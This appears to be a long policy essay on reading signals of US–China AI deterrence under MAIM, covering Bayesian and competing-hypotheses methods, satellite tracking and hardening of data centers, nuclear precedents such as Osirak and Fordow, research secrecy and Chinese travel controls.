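In August 1969, several American intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union might soon attack China and destroy its young nuclear program. Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, describes how the CIA used the scare to test Bayes' rule. Six analysts began with estimates of the probability of an attack that ranged from 20% to 85%. Each week in September, they listed relevant events and judged how likely each one was if an attack was coming and if it was not. For five of the six, the rule produced lower probabilities than their intuition did, and no attack came. This is weak evidence that the rule improves forecasts, because any method that lowered the estimates would have looked more accurate.

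Fisk put more weight on the written record, which showed where the analysts disagreed. When the Soviet premier visited Beijing that September, one analyst considered the trip irrelevant and another saw it as a strong sign that there would be no war. Supporters and critics of MAIM could use the same procedure to find out which of their disagreements are about the evidence and which come from their priors.

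The evidence for Heuer's method, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), is no better. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization to be trained in ACH or not. The analysts then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a man belonged to. The right answer depended partly on the size of each tribe. Nine of the 25 trained analysts got it right, compared with eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Only three trained analysts took tribe size into account, compared with 13 untrained ones. ACH has no step for prior probabilities, which may be why the training seems to have led people to neglect them. The researchers saw no reason why ACH would work better on real problems, which are messier.

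Both methods therefore seem useful mainly for letting others inspect a judgment. The probabilities still come from people, who may know very little about how Beijing or Washington makes decisions.

### Two signs with one cause

Suppose the observer in the invented example sees both the underground sites and the unanswered message. If, under each explanation, seeing one sign does not change the chance of seeing the other, the observer can multiply their probabilities. The chance of seeing both is then 2% if threats help, 18% if they harm and 7.5% if they have no effect. Combining these figures with the priors gives a probability of about 6% that threats help, 51% that they harm and 43% that they have no effect, so harm becomes the leading explanation.

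But a crisis over Taiwan could produce both signs by itself. A government that expected war would want to protect its computing and might also stop answering messages. Suppose, for simplicity, that such a crisis has a 5% chance under every explanation and always produces both signs, while the overall probability of each sign stays the same. The chance of seeing both signs is now 5% if threats help, about 19% if they harm and about 10% if they have no effect. The estimates become 11% for help, 44% for harm and 44% for no effect, so harm is slightly less probable than it was after the message alone.

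A crisis will produce both signs whichever explanation is true, so an observer who already knows that one is under way should keep the estimates at 25%, 25% and 50%. Multiplying the likelihoods of the two signs would count the effects of a single crisis twice and raise the estimate for harm to 51%.

The CIA's analysts had a simpler version of this problem. One analyst might list a Soviet diplomatic approach to the United States and another a war-related contact between the two countries, when both items referred to the same conversation. Fisk's group merged such items, and Schweitzer told analysts to rate only one of any pair that overlapped. Three newspaper articles about one satellite image are likewise a single sign. ACH may make double counting easier. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) cites critics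 who argue that rating items one by one discourages analysts from considering how they are connected.

Zlotnick pointed out a related problem with catch-all explanations. The explanation that deterrence has no effect covers both calm relations and a dangerous quarrel about something other than AI. Once earlier events have made calm implausible, only the quarrel remains, and the next bad sign may be almost as likely in that case as it would be if deterrence were doing harm. Signs can therefore become less informative as relations get worse, which is when governments most want to interpret them.

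### Connecting a sign to a threat

To tell harm from no effect, an observer needs evidence that the threat made a difference. Timing is the easiest evidence to check. A government can cancel a meeting within days of a threat, but planning and digging an underground data center takes longer than a week, so a threat can't have caused a site that opens a week later.

Timing can also mislead. CNAS recommended its exercise on intervening against a Chinese AGI project shortly before the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel. The dates alone don't show that talk of intervention helped, because the two countries' leaders had already discussed AI in May and their governments may have agreed to the channel anyway.

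The causes of a threat can also make its effects hard to judge. Zlotnick discussed President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against placing strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst who applied Bayes' rule mechanically would reason that Kennedy was more likely to give such warnings if missiles were coming, and would raise the probability of missiles. Kennedy presumably hoped the warnings would lower it. Similarly, American threats against AI projects may change what China does, but the United States is also more likely to make them when relations are already bad. If talks then collapse, the bad relations could explain both the threats and the collapse.

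A response is better evidence if it grows with the threat and shrinks when the threatening state withdraws the threat or adds an assurance. The shrinking is more informative than the growth, because general tension tends to rise along with threats and could explain the growth. Some responses can't shrink, however. A government may resume a canceled dialogue, but it is unlikely to abandon a finished bunker.

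An observer can also compare the threatened activity with a similar one that nobody has threatened. In an invented example, the share of new AI training centers with heavy physical protection rises from 10% to 30% after a threat, while the share among new data centers for banks and telephone companies rises from 10% to 25%. A general fear of war would affect both groups, so it could explain 15 of the 20 percentage points of the rise among AI centers. The threat might explain the other 5. The comparison is less reliable if the groups differ in other ways. For instance, AI centers might contain more expensive equipment that would be worth protecting even without a threat. Forecasters can attempt a similar comparison in advance by estimating the chance of an agreement with and without a threat.

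### Writing down the readings beforehand

Supporters and critics of deterrence interpret signs such as hardening in opposite ways, so each side should commit to an interpretation before the signs appear. Heuer advised analysts to specify in advance which developments would change their minds, because doing so makes it harder to explain those developments away.

A useful record would define the sign, set a threshold and a deadline, and give the sign's probability under each explanation. For the incident channel, it might count a message as unanswered if no substantive reply arrives within 72 hours. Otherwise, a supporter could count a vague reply after three weeks as an answer while a critic counts it as a refusal. The threshold should also fit the base rate, because one new underground site may mean nothing in a country that builds several every year.

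Analysts should also record when a sign expires. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Zlotnick noted that even an analyst who trusted such assurances should give them less weight as time passed, because governments reconsider their decisions. Schweitzer's group handled this by dropping old evidence and recalculating from a fixed span of recent events. By the same reasoning, China's willingness to set up an incident channel in September 2026 will be poor evidence of its attitude in 2028.

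People may also adjust their numbers to get the answer they want. Schweitzer found this happened occasionally while the charts named each analyst. It almost stopped when the group removed the names and gave analysts a separate place to publish their hunches. People who have argued in public for or against MAIM would probably be more tempted, which is a reason to collect their probabilities before the events.

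Leaders can ignore even a clear sign. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites an argument that American intelligence gave unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but that presidents and defense officials did not widely recognize the warnings because they were pursuing other policies. A government that has built its AI strategy on threats might likewise fail to recognize signs that the threats were backfiring. It could reduce that risk by deciding beforehand what it would do if a threshold were crossed, such as offering a specific assurance.

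### When silence is evidence

The absence of a sign can also be informative. Heuer recalled the Sherlock Holmes story in which the vital clue was a dog that did not bark. But an absence counts as evidence only if an explanation implies that observers should have seen the sign by now.

Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, American intelligence had reported no indication that it would do so soon. Heuer objected that India had good reason to hide its preparations, so the analysts should have asked whether they could realistically expect to see signs of them. The same question applies to secret AI projects. Suppose outsiders have a 20% chance of finding a hidden computing site within a year. They would then find nothing 80% of the time if the site exists and 100% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is only 1.25, so a year of searching without finding anything is weak evidence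 that there is no site.

An idle incident channel may mean that one government is refusing to use it, or that there has been no incident to report. The silence becomes evidence of refusal once outsiders know of an incident that the agreement covers, or know that one side sent a message and was waiting for a reply.

In the invented example, the chance that the message gets an answer is 95% if threats help, 70% if they harm and 85% if they have no effect. An observer who learned that an answer had arrived would then give these three explanations probabilities of about 28%, 21% and 51%. These are close to the priors, because governments usually answer such messages under all three explanations.

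## Protection and dispersal of data centers

A country can't easily fake where it puts its data centers or how it protects them. A large site costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so a government would rarely build one just to send a message, and other countries can monitor construction by satellite without permission. These signs are still difficult to interpret, because the most informative activity happens indoors. An underground site also may not be a response to deterrence, since companies were putting computers inside mountains long before anyone proposed MAIM.

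### What outsiders can see

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, researchers start from news, permits and company statements, then search satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse.

Cooling equipment is the most useful of these for estimating size, because nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat. Epoch counts the cooling units, estimates each unit's capacity from the number and size of its fans, and uses the total to estimate the power of the computers inside. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and its model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the site listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, equivalent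 to about 212 MW by standard industry conversions. Most estimates are less exact, but Epoch expects 80% of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The method can fail when analysts misidentify the equipment. They first estimated Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside.

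Satellites can't see the chips inside a data center or what they are computing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts this limit but argues that images are a good check on company announcements, which did not always match what was on the ground at the two sites it studied. Thermal images don't identify the workload either. One satellite company's infrared image, published in Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, shows heat escaping from a Bitcoin mine in Texas. Scher and Thiergart (2025) judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that satellites are unlikely to tell AI data centers from other kinds.

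Chip purchases provide some of the missing information, because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI data on the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, however, and some chips are sold on the black market. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought into China chips with the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Smugglers hide chips to get around export controls, so a missing chip is not in itself a sign that anybody fears sabotage.

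Satellite images also can't show digital security or staff vetting. This is a serious gap, because MAIM's escalation ladder starts with espionage and covert interference, and a government that took the threat seriously might begin by cutting network connections and vetting staff. Siting and construction mostly show how a government responds to the fear of bombs and drones.

Public tracking is also weakest in China. Epoch estimated on December 3, 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses an 86-site version of the data, attributes its count of only three Chinese sites to the limits of what open sources can verify. Intelligence agencies presumably see more, but outsiders cannot check their conclusions.

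### From cleared land to working chips

Outsiders can still learn a lot about a Chinese site once they know where it is. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, starting from bare ground. Epoch treats a building as running when, among other signs, colored smears in the image show that the fans on its cooling towers are turning.

| Date | Stage | Estimated computer power | Estimated H100-equivalents |
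|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | First building running | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Second building running | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Third building running | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| Early 2028 (projected) | Five buildings running | 351 MW | 141,000 |

The first building took 20 months from the start of land clearing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years for very large sites to go from the start of construction to 1 GW. Low-resolution images arrive about every three days in good weather, so cleared land is visible quickly. The images don't show the interior being fitted out, so Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation unless cooling or power is still missing.

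These lead times limit what can be learned from siting today. MAIM appeared in March 2025. If a company had broken ground that month and built at Horinger's pace, its site would not start up until November 2026. A response to the talk of military strikes in August 2026 might appear as cleared land in 2027 and as a working data center in 2028 or later. Horinger cannot be a response to MAIM, because the land clearing there came 17 months before MAIM appeared.

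Changes at existing data centers are the earliest physical signs of a response because they take the least time. A company can put up blast walls or anti-drone netting in weeks or months, and an army can station an air-defense battery nearby even sooner.

If a country is dispersing its data centers, the share of its compute in its largest sites should fall. Nobody seems to publish that share regularly, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. It also reports that Horinger has only 7% of the computing capacity of the largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. American companies could also be scattering smaller sites, but if they feared an attack on their data centers, we would not expect them to keep expanding the largest ones.

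### How large a hidden site could be

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how small a site must be before outsiders can no longer find it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. They conclude that outsiders can mostly find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. They base this figure on a single study, in which a classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below 10 MW.

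Deliberate concealment makes the problem harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Their rough upper bound, based on unaccounted-for chips, is about a million.

A small hidden site, with 10,000 H100s, would be much more useful for cheating on a strict agreement than for winning an open race. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second. If a training run used 40% of that, 10,000 of them would perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second. They would pass 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 35 hours, and could finish a run a hundred times larger in under five months. In an open race, though, they would compete with sites like Colossus 2, which Epoch's figures imply has more than a million H100-equivalents, over a hundred times as many.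 Concealment may therefore become more tempting as negotiated limits get closer.

Hiding a large data center on the seabed would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) finds that power and cooling for 100,000 H100s would be manageable underwater but maintenance would not. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and common repairs such as reseating a cable connector have to be done by hand. The builders would also need cable-laying ships, and the world has only about 60, which others can track. However, a Chinese company has run commercial underwater data centers off Hainan since 2023, so an underwater data center is not suspicious in itself.

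Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that the largest data centers could easily go underground, because they are too big and give off too much heat. A mountain can protect the chips, but their heat must still be released outside, and an attacker could stop the computers by destroying the cooling equipment there. Smaller data centers can clearly be buried.

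### Arnold's observability problems

Even perfect knowledge of data centers might not show how close a country is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold's essay for AI Frontiers argues that this undermines MAIM, since a state has to know when to intervene. Arnold describes four problems:

- Compute, chips and data centers are unreliable measures of progress. Better algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient use of data may matter just as much, and the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed comparatively little hardware.
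- Progress may come in bursts, so a breakthrough could be complete before a rival has detected it and decided what to do.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, may share the work, which stretches the agencies trying to watch them.
- Spying can itself cause a crisis, because the spy who checks on a rival's progress is also well placed to steal it. The rival may respond with disinformation that makes its projects look less advanced than they are.

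These problems can lead a state to see a threat that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Arnold imagines that the United States notices China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage what it believes is a superintelligence project, when China only wanted the chips for a nationwide cloud service. In the opposite case, American spies miss a new model architecture and the United States fails to act.

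Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they again blame the race rather than MAIM. In response to a similar worry about speed, they cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give a rival time to disrupt it.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not make a rival's progress easier to observe. A six-month recursion could start and finish inside buildings that satellites had photographed years earlier. Observers can infer from construction that a country is acquiring the capacity for a dangerous project, and perhaps that it expects an attack, but not that the project has begun.

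### Does hardening show hostility?

Hendrycks and Khoja treat a rival's hardening of its data centers as a sign of belligerence only if the rival also keeps refusing transparency and negotiation after others have begun to escalate. Mazarr wants the United States to harden and disperse its own computing, hide parts of it, defend it actively and add spare capacity, so that nobody thinks a first strike would succeed.

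Hardening data centers and refusing inspections are together better evidence than hardening alone, but a frightened government might do both. It could refuse inspections for fear that they would reveal where to attack, and it would become more frightened as the other side escalated. Escalation therefore makes both explanations more plausible and does little to show which is right.

Mazarr's argument draws on the Cold War, when each superpower protected enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack. This was stabilizing partly because a missile in a hardened silo does nothing until somebody launches it, so its owner can safely wait. A hardened data center keeps working, so if a recursion can produce a decisive advantage within months, protecting the building also protects the project that the rival most wants to stop. Mazarr does not expect such a sudden advantage, and the analogy is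 more convincing if he is right.

Mazarr's recommendation to hide infrastructure is harder to justify than his others. He also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI programs, which would be more difficult if China hid its infrastructure too. Hardening and spare capacity could make a first strike less attractive even if each government knew where the other's infrastructure was.

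A hardened site can also cause suspicion without any sign that it contains AI. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests that a large military complex near Beijing might conceal an AGI data center. Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that China would hide the evidence if the program existed. By that reasoning, a lack of evidence could never count against the suspicion. One analyst's article is weak evidence of what the American government believes, but it shows how protection that Mazarr would consider stabilizing can make a rival suspicious.

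### Ordinary reasons to dig in or spread out

Companies were putting data centers in bunkers and tunnels well before 2025. The Chinese company Tencent began trial operation of one in hillside tunnels in Guizhou province in 2018, with plans for about 300,000 servers. The Swedish internet provider Bahnhof opened one in a Cold War bunker under Stockholm in 2008, and a company in Norway opened another in a former mine in 2017. These sites offer physical security and often cheap cooling. Another tunnel data center in Guizhou would therefore be weak evidence of a reaction to American threats.

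China also had a policy of spreading its computing before MAIM. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes the "East Data, West Computing" program, which began in 2022 and directs data centers towards western and inland regions with cheaper power and land, including hubs in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou. A year after the program began, China had 633 large or hyperscale data centers. Anyone who first counted them in 2026 might mistake an old industrial policy for a reaction to sabotage threats. Arnold's example of chips bought for a nationwide cloud is close to what China was doing.

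Power is the main constraint on where large sites can go, so a better indicator may be whether companies give up cheap electricity for protection. A company that follows the program's map to cheap electricity is behaving as it would have without any threat. If a company instead built under a mountain, far from any hub, and gave up cheap electricity to do so, it would be paying for protection, and observers should look into the reason.

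Preventing theft is another ordinary motive for protecting data centers. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a 2025 report that mentions the theft of intellectual property from a large American company's AI data center and an attack on a component at a similar site that could have shut down the whole facility for months. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings designed to protect AI models against the most capable states, with few network connections and restricted physical access. An American company might build one only to keep its model from being stolen, but a Chinese analyst would see a site that had become harder to spy on and sabotage.

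The Iranian drone strikes on three Amazon data centers in March 2026 gave operators another reason to protect their buildings. This reason applies even to a company that runs banking software in the Gulf, whatever it thinks about superintelligence. The strikes probably made protection more common around the world, so new blast walls in late 2026 are weaker evidence of a response to deterrence against AI projects than they would have been in 2025.

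The type of protection can help show which attacker a builder fears. Netting and thin walls are a sensible defense against small drones, while tens of meters of rock make sense mainly against the heavy bombs and missiles of a major power. Burying a new AI site deep underground suggests a fear of American attack more than netting does, though the older tunnels show that there can be other reasons for deep burial.

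### Osirak and Fordow

Iraq's nuclear program shows that where a government builds its facilities can reveal that it expects an attack, though the evidence may come late. In June 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor that stood in the open near Baghdad and was subject to international inspections. Iraq then put much more effort into enriching uranium in secret. Historians disagree about how far the bombing caused this, since Iraq may already have wanted a weapon.

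The secret sites did not look like bunkers. David Kay, who led some of the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, described a large enrichment plant at Tarmiya that had no security fence. Its electricity came through a buried cable from a 150 MW substation several kilometers away. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about that much power. Foreign governments did not understand what Tarmiya was for until after the war, about ten years after Osirak. Satellites are far better now, but a search of Iraq for fortified sites would have missed Tarmiya.

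Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, and later told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that threats of military attack had led it to prepare protected backup sites. Iran said it assigned Fordow to enrichment in the second half of 2007 so that work could continue if its main plant at Natanz were bombed. Commercial satellite images showed construction at Fordow between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Iran informed the IAEA of the plant only in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders revealed it.

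The digging was thus visible at least three years before the public learned its purpose. Iran's explanation also fits both sides of the dispute over hardening. A country would want a backup plant under a mountain whether it feared an attack or planned to build a bomb in secret, so Iran's late declaration of the plant was more incriminating than its underground location.

IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow after 2009, so its depth did not prevent inspection. The United States still bombed the plant in June 2025. A government deciding whether to declare a protected AI site will probably remember this and may conclude that admitting inspectors does not prevent an attack.

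### Telling protection from concealment

Hardening should therefore count for little by itself. It matters more whether outsiders could still tell what the site is and how much compute it contains. If they can, the protection is compatible with negotiated limits, even if it annoys a government that wants to keep sabotage as an option. Concealment that prevents them from finding out is a bad sign for the talks, whether the motive is fear or ambition.

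The superpowers made a similar distinction in 1972. Their treaty on missile defenses banned deliberate concealment that would impede verification by satellites and other national means, but it did not require either side to change its current construction practices. They still had to negotiate how the distinction applied. When American crews put shelters over Minuteman missile silos while upgrading and hardening the silos, the Soviet Union complained that the shelters blocked its view. The United States eventually made the shelters smaller but kept the hardened silos.

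For AI data centers, the following details would help to separate the two.

| Detail | Protection that allows inspection | Concealment that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The government reports the site before construction | It reports the site only after others have found it |
| Construction | Thick walls or tunnels at a known address | Covers over the digging, or a false purpose on the permit |
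| Power and cooling | A supply that outsiders can measure, and cooling equipment in plain view | A buried cable, or power and heat mixed with a factory's |
| Interior | Rooms match the drawings | Rooms are missing from the drawings |
| Chips | The number fits the purchases and the power use | Front companies buy chips that never appear in a declared site |

Satellites can already check parts of the rows on construction, power and cooling, but checking the other rows requires cooperation or good spies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests borrowing the IAEA's practice of verifying a facility's design, which could show whether a data center has hidden rooms. It warns that inspections would struggle to find undeclared sites with strong operational security, so checks on declared buildings would have to be combined with chip tracking.

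All of these details vary with local building practice. Chinese builders often enclose a substation in an ordinary rectangular building, and substations in hot countries may be indoors to keep them cool. An enclosed substation would be suspicious in Texas but not in Inner Mongolia, so an observer should compare a Chinese AI site with other Chinese data centers of the same age and size.

A specific offer would be more informative than further observation. The United States could propose that it and another country each let the other's inspectors count the chips and measure the power at one hardened site, without mapping its defenses. It could also promise not to attack declared sites, which would give a government that had refused inspections out of fear some reason to accept. Given what happened at Fordow, a refusal would not prove hostile intentions, but it would be better evidence of them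 than a refusal made under threat with nothing offered in return.

Protection against theft makes it harder to offer inspections, because a company that has spent heavily on keeping outsiders away from its models will not want foreign inspectors near its servers. Inspectors could start at the edge of the site, where they can measure the power supply and count chips as they arrive without touching the machines that hold the models.

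## Secrecy in research, models and travel

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that papers on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, Flyorov concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a nuclear weapon, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one too. Soviet intelligence confirmed the Western project, and in 1943 the government recalled Flyorov from the front.

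The silence was informative because Flyorov knew how much physicists had been publishing. They discovered fission at the end of 1938 and wrote about a hundred papers on it within a year. Flyorov had helped to discover a new form of fission in 1940 and had reason to expect foreign colleagues to respond. Commercial secrecy couldn't explain the gap, because nobody was selling nuclear power yet. Physicists sometimes withheld results from competitors, but this delayed individual papers and didn't remove a whole subject from the journals. The war was a better explanation, since it took many physicists away from their laboratories, but it would have reduced publishing in other branches of physics too.

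Observers who know how often papers usually appear can calculate how likely a gap is to occur by chance. If papers appear independently at an average of r a month, the chance of seeing none in t months is e^(−rt). At a hundred fission papers a year, or about eight a month, a month with none would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 months. Suppose an AI company publishes an average of three detailed technical reports a year. The chance of seeing no reports would be 37% over four months and 5% over a year. A gap would have to last 32 months to be as unlikely as one month without fission papers.

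Even in this favorable case, the sign came late. American physicists began withholding fission papers in 1940, about two years before Flyorov's letter, and the missing papers could not show how large the project was or how close it was to a bomb. The secrecy also helped persuade a rival to build its own bomb. After the war, the secrecy loosened. APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement to the journal *Physical Review* that the US Army wanted to release scientific information where this would not endanger national security.

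### What outsiders can count

AI research, unlike fission research in 1940, already supports a large industry. In March 2023, two years before anyone proposed MAIM, OpenAI left the model's size, hardware and training compute out of its GPT-4 technical report, citing competition and safety. A 2026 report that leaves out the same details is therefore weak evidence that anybody fears sabotage.

Observers can track secrecy by recording which details the reports on major models include, such as training compute, data sources and safety test results. This is more useful than counting papers, because a company can publish more every year while leaving out whatever matters most. As long as companies list individual authors, observers can also check whether well-known researchers stop appearing. Some Soviet physicists guessed as early as 1940 that the United States had a nuclear program because prominent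 scientists' names had disappeared from the journals.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition of an annual rating run from Stanford University, roughly measures how much companies disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were most secretive about their training data and training compute. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. But the 2025 edition also changed its criteria, which may explain part of the fall. It rated the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time, so it can't show whether they became more secretive after MAIM appeared.

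Business models seem to explain some of the differences in transparency between companies. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the others on "upstream" questions, which cover what goes into building a model. Fear of sabotage could still have contributed, because the more secretive group includes most of the largest AI projects, which would be the most likely targets. Stanford HAI attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency, and less to industry-wide pressures.

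Open-weight releases give a different ranking. DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 were open-weight models, which anybody could download, while OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 were not. By this measure the two Chinese companies were more open than most of their American rivals. Yet Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that DeepSeek and Alibaba, like Anthropic and xAI, did not submit transparency reports for the 2025 index. A company can release a model's weights and still say very little about how it made the model. If a company that had regularly released the weights of its best models stopped doing so, outsiders could easily date the change, but the company might have stopped only because it wanted to charge for them.

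Conference attendance is easy to count but hard to interpret, because either government may have kept a Chinese scientist from attending a conference in California. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because researchers had trouble getting American visas. Attendance at conferences in Singapore would be a better measure, since Chinese citizens can visit without a visa.

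### Who may leave China

China has controlled foreign travel by executives of state companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics for years. In 2026 it extended these controls to private AI companies. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 26, 2026) reports that some people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad.

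The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) summarizes a September 28 Bloomberg report that the controls have been extended further. They now cover well-known startup founders, and the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives need approval even for short trips. This is not a complete ban on travel, and it is unclear whether the same rules apply to the families of everyone restricted. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, so the number of people affected is uncertain.

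A related public regulation took effect on September 15. It lets China stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export or import rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). People who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security can be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return. The regulation could affect more AI researchers if China adopts its draft export controls on AI technology. The immigration authority has tried to calm concerns by saying that ordinary travel will continue, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026).

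Most of the evidence suggests that China fears losing technology more than it fears an attack. The May controls came three months before the August talk of strikes on Chinese data centers, though more than a year after MAIM appeared. In April, China had blocked Meta from buying Manus, an AI startup with Chinese roots. The deal increased officials' worries about losing technology and talent, according to the Ukrainian site Internetua's summary (2026) of the September report. The summary adds that much of China's AI elite emerged after ChatGPT appeared, mostly in private companies. The controls may simply extend an old policy to experts in the private sector. Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) also describes the aim as protecting trade secrets. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) notes that China and the United States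 have each accused the other of stealing AI capabilities.

Beijing's reported controls fall on founders, executives and researchers, whose knowledge a foreign company would want to buy. This suggests that sabotage isn't Beijing's main worry, because we would then expect it to restrict the engineers who know how a data center is powered and guarded. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the people it restricts could also tell a foreign intelligence service how far a project had got.

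The United States has no general rule requiring private AI researchers to get permission to travel abroad, although people with security clearances must report foreign travel and sometimes wait for approval. An order requiring clearances for most staff at the leading AI companies would be the closest American equivalent to the Chinese controls.

Travel controls can hinder negotiation whatever their motive, because technical experts who can't leave the country can't easily explain to foreign counterparts what an inspection would involve. It would help to know which trips officials refuse. A government that approved visits to safety meetings but refused visits to foreign employers would be protecting its technology without closing off talks.

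### Why American companies withheld things in 2026

Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models because it fears misuse. In November 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available, with strong safeguards against dangerous uses in cybersecurity and biology. Only organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Anthropic announced both, so other governments know that the restricted version exists.

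Anthropic has also built a model that it did not release at all, called "Model 2" in the company's August 2026 report on risks from its AI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suggests that the company may have built it for specialized internal work, considered it too dangerous to release, or worried that releasing it would speed up competitors. An outsider who knew only that the model was unreleased could not tell which reason applied.

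In October, Anthropic began giving six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company gave competition as the reason, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

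Earlier METR reports provide a rough baseline. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The reviewers for the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerned Anthropic's February risk report, had access to five passages that the company had cut from the public version. The November redactions look much heavier. But the November assessment was about how Anthropic does research faster, which is what competitors would most like to know, so the change of subject could explain the difference.

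Fear of theft played a part in a dispute over cryptography. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China would steal the results. The discussions began in the summer and stayed secret for months. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and that these posed no immediate threat.

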